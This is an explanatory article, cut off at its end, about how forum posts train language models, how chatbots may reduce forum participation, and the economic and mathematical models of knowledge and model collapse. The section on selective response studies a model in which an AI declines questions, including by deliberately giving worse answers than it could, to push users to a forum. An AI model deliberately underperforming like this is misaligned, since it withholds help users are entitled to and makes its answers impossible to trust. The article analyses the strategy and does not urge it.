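# Online forums and AI that imitates their users: lost human participation, synthetic discussion and model collapse

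## How forums feed language models, and how the models could starve them

An online forum is a public site where members post questions or comments and other people reply. Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, is a forum for programmers, and Reddit hosts many others on all sorts of subjects. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. Companies trained these models partly on forum posts. The models can now answer many of the questions that people used to post, and the flow of new questions on Stack Overflow has dropped steeply since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) point out the irony that the models could displace the human behaviour that produced their training data.

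### What a forum holds that a manual does not

The few people who write a software manual guess what many readers will need, while forum users ask the questions they actually have and answer each other's. *Crowd documentation* (Parnin, Treude and colleagues, 2012) examined such questions and answers about the Android API, the set of commands through which a program uses the phone's software. More than 35,000 programmers had contributed, and their posts covered 87% of the API's classes (its main building blocks).

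Coverage alone doesn't show that the forum adds anything, since its users might just be repeating the manual. For a better test, Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, had a language model extract items of knowledge about 48 APIs from Stack Overflow answers and checked them against the official documents. On average, 34.4% of the items were missing from those documents. The figure is rough because the extraction makes some mistakes, but it is well above zero. Their categories include how fast a command runs, which other command would do the same job, and what conditions it needs to work at all, something official documents barely cover.

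A forum also preserves disagreement. Questions on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that grew out of Stack Overflow, drew almost three answers each on average, according to *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016). Users also comment on the answers, and by September 2017 Stack Overflow had 60.2 million comments, more than its questions and answers combined. *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?* (2019) lists corrections, warnings of errors and alternative solutions among their contributions. *Recommending Insightful Comments for Source Code using Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2018) reports, from a manual reading of 706 comments, that many draw on the commenter's experience at work, such as a bug they hit or a workaround that succeeded. Readers vote answers up or down, the asker can mark one as accepted, and the whole exchange stays public for others with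 the same problem.

### How forum posts became training data

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) give the best early record of how forum text was prepared for language models, describing how they built an 825-gibibyte collection of English text. Stack Exchange supplied 32.2 gibibytes of it, or 5.13% of the mix after weighting. For each question, they kept at most the three top-scoring answers, and only those with at least three upvotes. They kept only the plain text of questions and answers, which left out the comments and the corrections in them. The result was 15.6 million documents from 365 sites, with a "Q" in front of every question and an "A" in front of every answer. They also included comment threads from Hacker News, where people discuss technology articles, and left each commenter's name in place. Reddit's voters in effect chose another tenth of the mix, which consisted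 of web pages that qualified if the Reddit posts linking to them had a combined score of at least three.

Two years later, in *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described the data behind the first of Meta's LLaMA models. They took 78 gigabytes from the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, which made up 2% of the training mix, and preserved users' rankings by sorting the answers under each question from highest score to lowest. That 2% includes only the posts they added deliberately. Most of the rest of the mix came from general web crawls, which also contain forums. When Gao and colleagues listed the thousand most common 13-word strings in one such crawl, they found boilerplate from standard forum software among them.

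Developers also use votes to train a separate model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to steer a chatbot. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) found that such models needed fewer purpose-made human judgements if they were first trained on data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) scaled this up to about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers in which one had more net votes than the other. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each forum, models trained on Stack Exchange outperformed those trained on Reddit or Quora on all five tests. Votes on whether an answer works seem to be better training data than votes on whether members liked it, though the study did not isolate the reason.

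More recent examples come mostly from open projects. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2, a model with published training data, used 1.26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Stack Exchange text from a September 2024 copy of the network. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a question was included only if it had three votes and an accepted answer with five votes. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the developers of the successor model picked academically relevant Reddit communities and had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions. The Reddit users' knowledge therefore reached the model as synthetic text, meaning text produced by a language model. These questions made up 5.9% of a late training stage of 100 billion tokens. In a smaller trial, training text that was half such questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam for language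 models, by 3 points over web text alone.

It is harder to tell how much forum text the big commercial models are trained on. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that the first Llama report listed its data sources by name with the share of each, but later Llama reports have no equivalent list. Companies' licensing deals with forums suggest that they still want the material.

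### From predicting a thread to replacing it

Training adjusts a language model so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. After training on millions of documents in which an answer follows the letter "A", the model will most likely continue a question and an "A" with an answer. After enough threads with usernames in them, it will most likely continue a username with the sort of comment such a person leaves. The same training therefore teaches it both to answer questions and to imitate forum members. User simulation means having a model write what a particular person, kind of person or community would say. Anyone can do it by asking a chatbot for six replies to a post, including a grumpy one.

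A model's likely reply is usually true when thousands of people have asked the same question, but when only three have, the model has to rely on similar cases and the likely reply may be false. Rare facts, opinions and turns of phrase make up the tail of a body of text. There are many of them, and they account for a good part of what a forum offers beyond a manual.

### The loop

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues connect the worry to an older "paradox of re-use", in which Google's summaries draw on Wikipedia while giving people less reason to visit it. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) describes the language-model version as a feedback loop in which AI systems erode the human sources they rely on. The loop has five links, and each could fail while the others hold.

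1. Imitation: models learn to write the answers and comments that forum users would write.
2. Substitution: people ask a model, or have it simulate a discussion, instead of posting on a forum.
3. Crowding out: synthetic posts take the attention, trust or moderators' time that human posts depend on, so the people who stayed post less.
4. Scarcity and contamination: less new human-written text appears, and synthetic text slips unintended into data that researchers and companies collect as if people had written it.
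5. Degradation: later models, trained on that data, imitate people or answer questions worse.

In an invented example, a programmer named Ines uses Larder, a new software library that stores downloaded data on disk. Version 2 empties the store when the computer's clock goes back an hour in autumn, and she loses a day's work. Ten years ago she would have posted a question on a forum. One person would have told her to switch the clock setting to universal time, another would have told her to go back to version 1, and a third would have commented that the clock setting does nothing on Windows. The next five hundred people with the same problem would have found the page by searching.

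Now Ines asks a chatbot, which was trained on many threads about similar libraries and answers in their style. Suppose its third suggestion works. The fix stays in her chat history. Her colleague Tom has less luck and goes to the forum, where somebody has pasted in a fluent machine-written answer naming a setting that Larder does not have. The one member who knows Larder well has spent the evening reporting posts like that and never sees Tom's question. A year later, a company collects the forum's text to train its next model. The text about Larder includes the nonexistent setting but not Ines's fix, so the next model recommends the setting.

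The story could go differently at several points. A model that can read and run Larder's source code may find the fault without a forum thread to learn from. If the company trains on Ines's chat, its next model will learn the fix, but other companies' models won't. People may also keep posting the questions that models handle badly, including those about new software like Larder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that since ChatGPT's release, topics with little accumulated data have made up a growing share of Stack Overflow's questions, while the share on well-covered topics has fallen. Worse models would also give people a reason to return to the forum, provided that it still had members.

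That proviso involves the network effect, in which a forum becomes more useful to each member as more people use it and less useful as they leave. Ines loses nothing by her choice, but the forum loses a question. If enough people choose as she did, the people who answer questions stop visiting, and the next person with a question finds a worse forum. The damage is "ecological" in the sense that it harms a shared system without any single user intending it. The word doesn't refer to electricity or carbon here.

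Model collapse is the extreme form of degradation, in which models trained generation after generation on earlier models' output lose accuracy or variety, starting with the rarest material in the data. Much depends on whether each generation's synthetic text replaces the earlier data or accumulates alongside it.

### Three harms

Writers on this subject often run together three losses that fall on different people.

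Forum members lose what Fono and colleagues describe as an open, collaborative space for exchanging knowledge. Those who answer questions also lose their audience and whatever they got from helping, and this can happen even if every chatbot answer is correct.

Conversations with a chatbot are not added to the public record, so people who would later have found those answers on a forum lose them, even if they never post. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an online commons turning into a private database. They add that the firm with the most users benefits both because it learns from its own conversations and because its competitors lose the open data they would have used to catch up.

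The third loss falls on future models and the people who rely on them. It gets the most attention but is the least certain, because developers have other things to train on, such as purchased data, chat logs, commissioned expert answers, and programs that the model can run and check. A forum could close, harming its members and readers, without any model getting measurably worse. A busy forum full of undisclosed synthetic posts could also be poor training data without its members noticing anything wrong.

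### How to tell what caused what

Posts on a forum may fall after a chatbot's release for reasons unrelated to it. Researchers usually account for this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group over the same period.

Suppose forum A falls from 1,000 questions a week to 600, a drop of 40%, while forum B, in a country where the chatbot is unavailable, falls from 500 to 450, a drop of 10%. If A would also have fallen by 10% without the chatbot, it would now have 900 questions a week, so the estimated effect is a loss of 300, or a third. Subtracting the percentage drops instead gives 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Researchers often work with logarithms, which give the one-third figure: ln(0.6) − ln(0.9) ≈ −0.41, equivalent to a fall of 33%.

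The estimate is right only if A would have declined at the same rate as B without the chatbot, which economists call the assumption of parallel trends. Suppose that A was already in trouble and would have fallen by 15% anyway. Then the chatbot's true effect is 600 against 850, or 29%, and the estimate is too high. Suppose instead that some people in B's country got round the block, and that B would have lost only 4% without them. Then A would have been at 960 without the chatbot, the true effect is 37.5%, and the estimate is too low. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with a Russian and a Chinese programming forum, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics then. They treat their estimate as a lower bound because some people on the comparison sites may have used ChatGPT too.

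Synthetic posts are also hard to count. AI-text detectors, which score how likely a text is to be synthetic, miss some synthetic posts and wrongly flag some human ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 posts are synthetic, and a detector catches 80% of the synthetic posts and wrongly flags 2% of the human ones. It flags 400 synthetic posts and 190 human ones. The total of 590 is a reasonable estimate of the number of synthetic posts, but the detector is very unreliable for identifying which posts are synthetic, because people wrote almost a third of those it flagged. A forum's ban on AI-generated content doesn't guarantee that the remaining posts are human either. Han and colleagues treat what remained on Stack Overflow after its ban as a stand-in for human writing, but acknowledge that enforcement was imperfect.

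Each link therefore calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | Where it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Experiments on whether people or software can tell a model's posts from a user's | Sounding like a member is different from knowing what the member knows |
| Substitution | Activity data with a comparison group; surveys of users | The forum may have been declining already |
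| Crowding out | Cases of flooded forums; members' and moderators' reports | The cases that become known are the dramatic ones |
| Scarcity and contamination | Counts of new posts; detectors run on samples of forums and web pages | Detector errors; synthetic text that people have edited |
| Degradation | Mathematical results on repeated training; experiments that train models on synthetic text | Developers filter and mix their data in ways that the experiments may not copy |

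Mathematical models of competition between a forum and an AI system are relevant to how the links connect, and especially to whether a forum that loses some of its members settles at a smaller size or empties. Activity data cannot easily separate substitution from crowding out, because a weekly count does not distinguish members who left for a chatbot from those who left in disgust at the chatbot's posts. The ideal test of degradation would use a comparison model trained on a web where people had kept posting as before, but no such web exists.

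## Mathematical models of a forum competing with an AI system

Post counts can show that a forum is shrinking, but not whether it will settle at a smaller size or empty, or whether the people who left are better off with a chatbot. Economists and computer scientists have studied these questions with mathematical models. In these models, a few formulas represent how useful the forum and the AI system are and how people choose between them. The models show what would have to be true for the loop to do harm, but they aren't evidence that the loop is happening. The formulas are simple enough that a reader can change one assumption and check whether the harm still occurs.

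### A forum that gets worse as people leave

In Braess's paradox, a new road can make every journey slower because each driver takes the route that is fastest for them, and together they clog it. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) describes a similar trap for a forum and a chatbot.

Time runs in rounds. In each round a share p of users take their questions to the AI system and the rest go to the forum. The AI's usefulness, A, falls with the number of rounds since the company last trained it, because its knowledge goes out of date. The forum's usefulness, F, falls as p rises, which is the network effect. Users look at how useful each option was in the current round and choose for the next round by a softmax rule, which sends more people to the better option but never quite all of them:

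p(next round) = e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βF))

The number β measures how strongly people respond to a difference between the two options. At β = 0 they split evenly, and at a very high β nearly all of them pick whichever option was better. The company earns money from each user and pays to run the system. It also chooses the rounds in which to train the system and pays extra each time. The forum makes no decisions. Taitler and Ben-Porat define welfare as average usefulness per user, pA + (1 − p)F, and compare the total over all rounds with the total if the AI did not exist and everyone used the forum.

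In the main example, A = 3 × 0.5^s, where s is the number of rounds since training, and F = 1 − p. The example runs for 20 rounds with β = 1, and everyone starts on the AI. Without the AI, each round would be worth 1 to the average user, for a total of 20.

Suppose the company trains only in round 1, when p = 1 and s = 0. The average user then gets 3, three times what the forum would have given them. For round 2, users compare an AI worth 3 with an empty forum worth 0, and the share choosing the AI is e³ / (e³ + e⁰) = 20.09 / 21.09, or about 0.953. The AI is now a round old and worth 1.5, and a forum with 4.7% of the users is worth 0.047. The average user gets 0.953 × 1.5 + 0.047 × 0.047 ≈ 1.43, which is still more than the 1 they would get if only the forum existed. Later rounds are calculated the same way.

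| Round | Share using the AI | AI's usefulness | Forum's usefulness | Average per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Users' cumulative total is higher with the AI than without it through round 6, and lower from round 7 onward. After 20 rounds, the total is about 12.2 with the AI and 20 without it.

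A profit-seeking company would not behave like this. In the example, it earns 1 per round if it has all the users, and running the system costs 0.6, so this behavior would lose it money from round 5. Under the most profitable schedule, the company retrains in rounds 4, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 17, at a cost of 0.504 each time. That brings the users' total to about 29.6, well above 20. Here the threat of losing users to the forum is enough to make the company keep its system reasonably up to date. Users would do best if the company trained in every round, which would give them about 57, but the company would then lose money in every round.

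The damage from a single training also depends heavily on β. By round 20 the AI is worth practically nothing, yet a third of users still choose it, because with β = 1 the softmax rule responds only weakly to differences in value. Their absence keeps the forum's value at 0.66. With β = 10 and everything else unchanged, almost everyone is back on the forum by round 8, and the total comes to 19.4, nearly what people would have had without the AI. But if users always pick the better option, with no randomness, the total drops to 6. Everyone starts on the AI and nobody goes back, because an empty forum is worth exactly 0 and an outdated AI is always worth slightly more. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume users like these when they prove that the ratio between the best possible welfare and the welfare under the most profitable schedule has no upper limit.

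### When the most profitable schedule does harm

Their Theorem 1 states that the company's most profitable training schedule can leave users worse off than they would be without the AI. The proof is a single example. The AI's usefulness is 3 × 0.5^s + 0.5, where s is the number of rounds since it was last trained, so it never falls below 0.5. The forum's usefulness is 0.51 − p, where p is the share of users on the AI. Each training costs as much as the company could earn over the whole period, so it never trains a second time. If everyone used the forum, each user would get 0.51, slightly more than the outdated AI offers. Instead, the model settles with 66% of users on the AI and the forum's usefulness at −0.15, which gives the average user about 0.28 per round. With only a third of users left on the forum, anyone who returned would get less from it than from the outdated AI, so the company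 keeps the other two-thirds without retraining.

The negative value is a flaw, since the model's own definitions require usefulness to be zero or more, but the theorem holds without it. If the forum's usefulness is instead 0.51 × (1 − p), which can't be negative, the average still settles at about 0.38, below 0.51. A more serious limitation is that the theorem proves only that harmful cases exist. It doesn't show how common they are, and this one depends on a training cost that a sensible company wouldn't pay a second time.

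In another of Taitler and Ben-Porat's examples, the forum's usefulness stays near 1 until the AI's share of users reaches about 80%, then drops abruptly to almost 0. If 70% of users start on the AI, they return to the forum within a few rounds, but if 80% do, the AI soon has nearly everyone. Taitler and Ben-Porat describe the AI's share in the second case as converging to 100%, but under their formulas, users return to the forum in round 12 if the company never retrains the AI. By then the AI's answers are worth so little that users drift away at random, and enough of them leave to make the forum useful again. Retraining before then would keep them on the AI, so in this model a forum can empty permanently, provided that the company keeps the AI reasonably up to date.

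The model also leaves out how a shrinking forum affects training data. Retraining restores the AI to full usefulness however few people still use the forum. If the company trained in every round, 95% of users would be on the AI, and retraining would still bring it fully up to date. In the model, the harm arises because the company has no reason to update its product, so Taitler and Ben-Porat propose that a regulator limit the number of rounds between trainings. More frequent training isn't an improvement in every model. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI system that pools knowledge, and find that if it updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn.

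### An AI system that declines some questions

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, include the AI's training data in their model. A new topic appears, such as a newly released programming library, and the AI has no data on it. Only questions that go to the forum add to the stock of data, D, and the AI's accuracy rises with D. The AI's owner can have it decline some questions so that people take them to the forum. "Declining" can mean anything from saying that it has too little data to deliberately giving a worse answer than it could.

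In the paper's example, the AI's accuracy is 1 − e^(−0.3D), the forum is always worth 0.5, β is 10, and there are ten rounds. If the AI always answers, hardly anyone uses it in round 1 because its accuracy is 0. By round 3 its accuracy is 0.44 and 35% of users have moved to it, although the forum is still better. Their questions no longer reach the forum, which slows the AI's learning. In round 5 the AI has 2.97 units of data and an accuracy of 0.59.

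If the AI instead answers no questions in the first four rounds, they all go to the forum. The AI then starts round 5 with 4 units of data and an accuracy of 0.70. By round 10 its accuracy is 0.74, compared with 0.70 if it had always answered. Over the ten rounds, the company's revenue is about 5% higher than if the AI had always answered, and users' welfare is about 8% higher. Nearly all of the users' gain comes from round 5 onward.

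Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that, if the accuracy function doesn't rise too steeply, answering fewer questions in any one round gives the AI more data and more users in every later round. They give cases in which this benefits the company but hurts users, and others in which it helps users at the company's expense. Answering fewer questions can, at best, nearly double welfare.

The example assumes that users know in advance when the AI will be silent. In the four silent rounds, only 0.7% of them try the AI, and the rest go straight to the forum. Real users would find out by asking, and many would then try a different chatbot. The silent company would lose customers to a rival that answered, and the rival could train on the same public forum posts. Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that competition between AI companies makes the analysis much more complex.

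This model has no network effect, because the forum is worth 0.5 however many people use it. The 2024 model has a network effect, but its AI doesn't need the forum's data. Neither model includes the full feedback loop, in which people leave, the forum gets worse, and the AI then has less to learn from.

### The collaboration game

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models an AI system that gets worse as more people use it, without including a forum. In its "collaboration game", people work in pairs, and each person can do the work themselves, have an AI do it, or do nothing. Doing the work themselves subtracts c_h from the worker's payoff and adds b/2 to both people's payoffs. Using AI subtracts a smaller amount, c_a, from the user's payoff and adds a/2 to both. Doing nothing changes neither payoff. Over time,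 people copy strategies with higher payoffs.

The AI's benefit falls as its use spreads:

a = b − mx

Here x is the share of people using AI, and m is the severity of model collapse. If m is 0, the AI always does as well as a person.

In an example with b = 4.5, c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5, everyone works when there is no AI, because a person who works gets 2.25 back from their own work at a cost of 2. Each person also gets 2.25 from their partner's work, so welfare, the average payoff, is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5.

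When the AI is added to the model, a person still receives their partner's contribution whatever they choose, so only the return on their own share of the work affects the choice. Human work has a return of 2.25 − 2 = 0.25, and AI work has a return of (4.5 − mx)/2 − 1.5 = 0.75 − mx/2. AI work has the higher return as long as mx is less than 1.

With m = 0.4, mx never gets above 0.4, so everyone switches. The AI's benefit falls to 4.1, and welfare is 4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6, slightly better than before.

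With m = 2, people switch until 2x = 1, so half of them use AI. The AI's benefit is 3.5. The average partner contributes 2, halfway between a human's 2.25 and an AI user's 1.75. A person doing human work therefore gets 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, and a person using AI gets the same. Welfare has fallen from 2.5 to 2.25, and nobody can do better by switching back alone.

The paper's Theorem 1 generalises this result. For any task that people would do without AI, welfare is lower at a stable mix of human and AI work than if the AI had never existed. In a stable mix, a worker gains equally from either kind of work, so b/2 − c_h = a/2 − c_a, which gives b − a = 2(c_h − c_a). Each person who uses AI saves c_h − c_a in effort but produces work worth 2(c_h − c_a) less. Average welfare therefore falls by x(c_h − c_a), which in the example is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The result holds even if the AI's benefit doesn't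 fall in a straight line, as long as it is falling at the stable mix.

The proof also shows that the harm comes from sharing the product rather than from model collapse, which determines how many people switch to AI. The factor of two arises because each worker bears only half the loss from their own poorer work, and their partner bears the other half. If people bore all of it, then with m = 2 they would stop switching when a quarter of them used AI, and welfare would stay at exactly 2.5. Even without model collapse, an AI whose benefit was fixed at 3.75 would still attract everyone and lower welfare to 2.25, the same loss as before.

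For the same reason, severe collapse can do less damage than moderate collapse. Welfare in this example is lowest at m = 1, where everyone ends up using AI and gets 2.0. At m = 10, the AI deteriorates so quickly that only a tenth of people use it, and welfare is 2.45. A little AI use would even raise welfare, which at m = 2 would peak at about 2.53 if an eighth of the population used AI.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover tasks that people wouldn't do without AI. If b is 3.5, a worker who puts in 2 gets back only 1.75, so nobody works and welfare is 0. Adding AI raises welfare to 1.6 with m = 0.4 and to 0.375 with m = 2. On a forum, this would mean that AI helps with questions nobody used to answer but may do harm on those that members used to answer well. The model fits forums only loosely, because much of the value of a forum answer goes to later readers outside the pair, which makes the answerer's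 share of the benefit even smaller than half.

Baumann and colleagues also model people who do two kinds of task, trivial and important, and out of habit use the same strategy for both. In their example, AI lowers welfare by 0.12 if all the work is important. The loss grows to 0.75 when trivial tasks take up 56% of people's time, because everyone then uses AI for both kinds of task. Above about 63%, people without AI would stop working altogether, and AI raises welfare instead. People who are used to writing emails with a chatbot may well paste its answers into a forum too, but measuring any such effect would take surveys and experiments.

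### Economic models of knowledge collapse

Economists use "knowledge collapse" to mean a loss of what people know, whereas model collapse happens to AI systems. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models a community of learners who choose between traditional methods and cheaper AI help. The AI's output clusters around the middle of what people know and misses the tail, but learners can still look for this rare knowledge if they think it is worth the cost. In the default version of the model, a 20% discount on AI-generated content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than they are without the discount.

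*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a mechanism closer to what happens on Stack Overflow, which it uses as an illustration. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mostly from getting their own system working again. A clear public explanation would help many later developers but bring the engineer little. The same effort produces both the private fix and the public knowledge, so an AI that supplies the fix removes the main reason for the effort, and no one produces the public knowledge.

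They represent the community's general knowledge by its precision, X, which is one divided by the variance of its best estimate of how things stand. People's effort adds E in each period, and changes in the world add a variance of V:

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + E) + V

Suppose X is 1 and V is 0.25. If effort adds 1, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and X rises to 1.33. If effort adds 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.08, and X falls to 0.92. The community has to add about 0.33 per period to keep X at 1.

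The loop arises because effort, E, itself depends on general knowledge, X. Studying the details of your own database crash is more rewarding if you know how databases work, while AI advice about that crash makes studying it less worthwhile. Better advice therefore lowers effort, which lowers general knowledge, and that further lowers the return on effort in the next period.

Whether this decline in knowledge stops depends on how strongly people cut their effort when its return falls. The critical value of this elasticity is 4, at which halving the return cuts effort to a sixteenth. Below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. Above 4, a community keeps its knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point; otherwise its knowledge falls to zero. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and past some level of accuracy every community's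 knowledge falls to zero. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, improving the advice beyond a certain accuracy lowers long-run welfare.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the collapse depends on this elasticity, which summaries often omit. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity because their analysis is purely theoretical. A cut of fifteen sixteenths when the return halves seems extreme for people who need to learn something for their jobs, but less so for forum volunteers, who can stop whenever they like.

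Complete collapse also requires the assumption that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes the AI's advice as becoming less reliable when general knowledge declines, but in the baseline equations the advice's precision never changes, and the advice becomes worthless only because of this assumption. The assumption is a strong one for programming. When the chatbot gives Ines a working fix for Larder, the invented library that deleted her data, the fix protects her data even if she has no idea how Larder works. If specific advice has some value of its own, people make some effort even when X is 0, and their effort adds to public knowledge, so X rises again. Knowledge could still settle at a low level above zero.

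Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes identical, non-overlapping generations whose members all want the same things, and argues that a more realistic population would change the stability results. This seems plausible for forums, where a few long-standing members who enjoy answering questions, and keep doing so whatever the reward, would be enough to keep E above zero.

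Acemoglu and colleagues relax another assumption, that only people create general knowledge. They add a constant stream of AI-generated knowledge, which they consider realistic where a machine can check the results, as in formal proofs. This again makes complete collapse impossible, but more accurate personal advice still lowers the long-run level of knowledge. Forums pool what people learn, and better pooling always raises welfare in the baseline model.

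### Testing the assumptions

The forum in both of Taitler and Ben-Porat's models can't sell its archive, build its own AI or change its rules. This assumption became outdated while they were writing the 2024 paper. As they note, Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI that May. A forum could sell its data and spend the money on keeping members, which would raise F, or it could refuse access to the data, which would lower A. Models of payment and cooperation cover these possibilities.

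The selective-response model also assumes that the AI gets data only from the forum. A company that learns from its own chats has much less reason to send users there. Suppose that each question the AI answers gives the company half as much useful data as a forum post would, because users report whether the fix worked. In the ten-round example, four rounds of silence would then raise welfare by only about 3.5%, and would lower the company's revenue by about 9% instead of raising it by 5%.

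Several of the models assume that AI quality falls but do not derive the decline. In the 2024 model, quality falls with time since training, which is reasonable for a chatbot that answers from memory but less so for one that looks up current documentation. In the collaboration game, it falls with use, and whether welfare rises or falls depends on how fast quality declines. With b = 4.5 and the same costs as before, welfare rises from 2.5 to 3 if m is 0, but it falls once m is above 0.5. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) similarly multiplies AI quality by a factor that shrinks as people use AI more. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that several prominent collapse scenarios are readily avoidable. If so, m could be close to zero, but training experiments are needed to test this.

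The fall in the number of questions on Stack Overflow can't show which of these models describes real forums, because a good chatbot would draw people away under any of them. Evidence about what happens after people leave would be more useful.

| Model | Observations that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Braess-type model (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) | An AI that nobody has retrained for a year still answers questions about new software well; or a forum that has lost most of its questions answers the rest as quickly and as well as before |
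| Selective response (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) | People whom a chatbot turns away ask another chatbot or give up; or the forum posts that result don't improve later models |
| Collaboration game (Baumann and colleagues) | A lasting mix of human and AI work leaves the people who share the product better off than before, after counting their effort; or AI quality holds steady as use spreads |
| Cheap AI help (Peterson) | People with access to cheap AI answers look for rare knowledge as often as before, and their beliefs are just as accurate |
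| Private fixes and public knowledge (Acemoglu and colleagues) | People who get accurate personal advice contribute as much to public knowledge as before; an elasticity below 4 would rule out only the slide to zero, not the decline |

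## Why training on a model's own output loses rare content

In the collaboration game, Baumann and colleagues assumed a value for the severity of model collapse. Other theorists have tried to derive the deterioration from models simple enough to solve on paper. Some prove that collapse is certain, and others that errors stay bounded. These results mostly don't conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the old data and what errors the new data contains.

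*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of error that build up from one generation of models to the next. The main one is that a model learns from a limited number of posts, which may lack rare content by chance. The second is limited capacity. If half of a forum's members say that a job takes two minutes and half say ten, a model that can represent only one peak in the distribution of answers will centre its own on six minutes, which no member said. The third arises when the training procedure fails to find the best fit the model is capable of. These errors can partly cancel out or make each other worse. For instance, a model with more capacity may capture the true pattern better or copy the noise more closely.

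Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the rare content in the tail of the data distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often far less varied.

### How a rare opinion disappears

Suppose that one in every 1,000 posts on a large forum recommends an unusual fix, and a company trains a model on 1,000 posts drawn at random. The chance that none of those posts recommends the fix is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Suppose also that the model reproduces the proportions in its sample exactly, so the only error comes from the sample's finite size. If the fix is missing from the sample, the model never recommends it, and neither do later models trained only on that sample or on text generated from it.

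If the fix does get into the sample, it faces a similar risk of being left out of the next generation's sample. Its expected share stays at one in 1,000, but the chance that it has disappeared keeps rising because a loss is permanent. If each model trains on 1,000 posts written by the previous model, that chance is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

Two hundred fixes as rare as this one would together make up a fifth of the forum's posts. After ten generations, only about 32 would be left, but on average they would still make up a fifth of the posts. Measuring how much of the text was about unusual fixes would therefore not reveal the loss.

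The process stops only when all the posts are the same. The chance that a given opinion is the last one left equals its original share, so the rare fix has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over and otherwise vanishes. With 1,000 posts per generation, all different at the start, reaching this final state takes about 2,000 generations on average, and larger samples take longer. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Early collapse is much faster. An item expected to appear once in a sample of any size has a 37% chance of being lost in the first generation.

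### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose members' estimates of how long a job takes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A model fits a bell curve to 100 estimates, generates 100 new ones from it, and passes them to the next model. Each model fits its curve by maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the curve that makes its data most probable.

This method slightly underestimates the variance, a measure of how spread out the values are, because it measures spread around the sample's own average, and the sample lies closer to that average than to the true one. With 100 values, the fitted variance is on average 99/100 of the variance of the curve that generated them. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original.

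Most chains of models do worse than that, because a few chains that happen to have a large variance pull up the average. The median chain keeps only about 13%.

The standard correction for the 1% bias is to divide by 99 instead of 100. Shumailov and colleagues use this correction, which keeps the expected variance constant, and prove that the variance of any single chain still shrinks to zero with probability 1. In the example, the median chain would keep about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations. Developers train one chain of models, not the average of many, so *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining collapse by the probability that a single chain goes wrong.

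Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the centre of the curve drifts, not because the tail disappears. The unlimited growth also depends on correcting the variance estimate for bias. The curve narrows with or without that correction, but under plain maximum likelihood it narrows quickly enough that the expected squared drift of its centre never exceeds the original variance.

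In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that this kind of collapse occurs unless the samples grow fast enough or the old data are kept. If each sample were twice as big as the last, the expected losses would be 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, for a total of only about 2%.

### Replacing and accumulating

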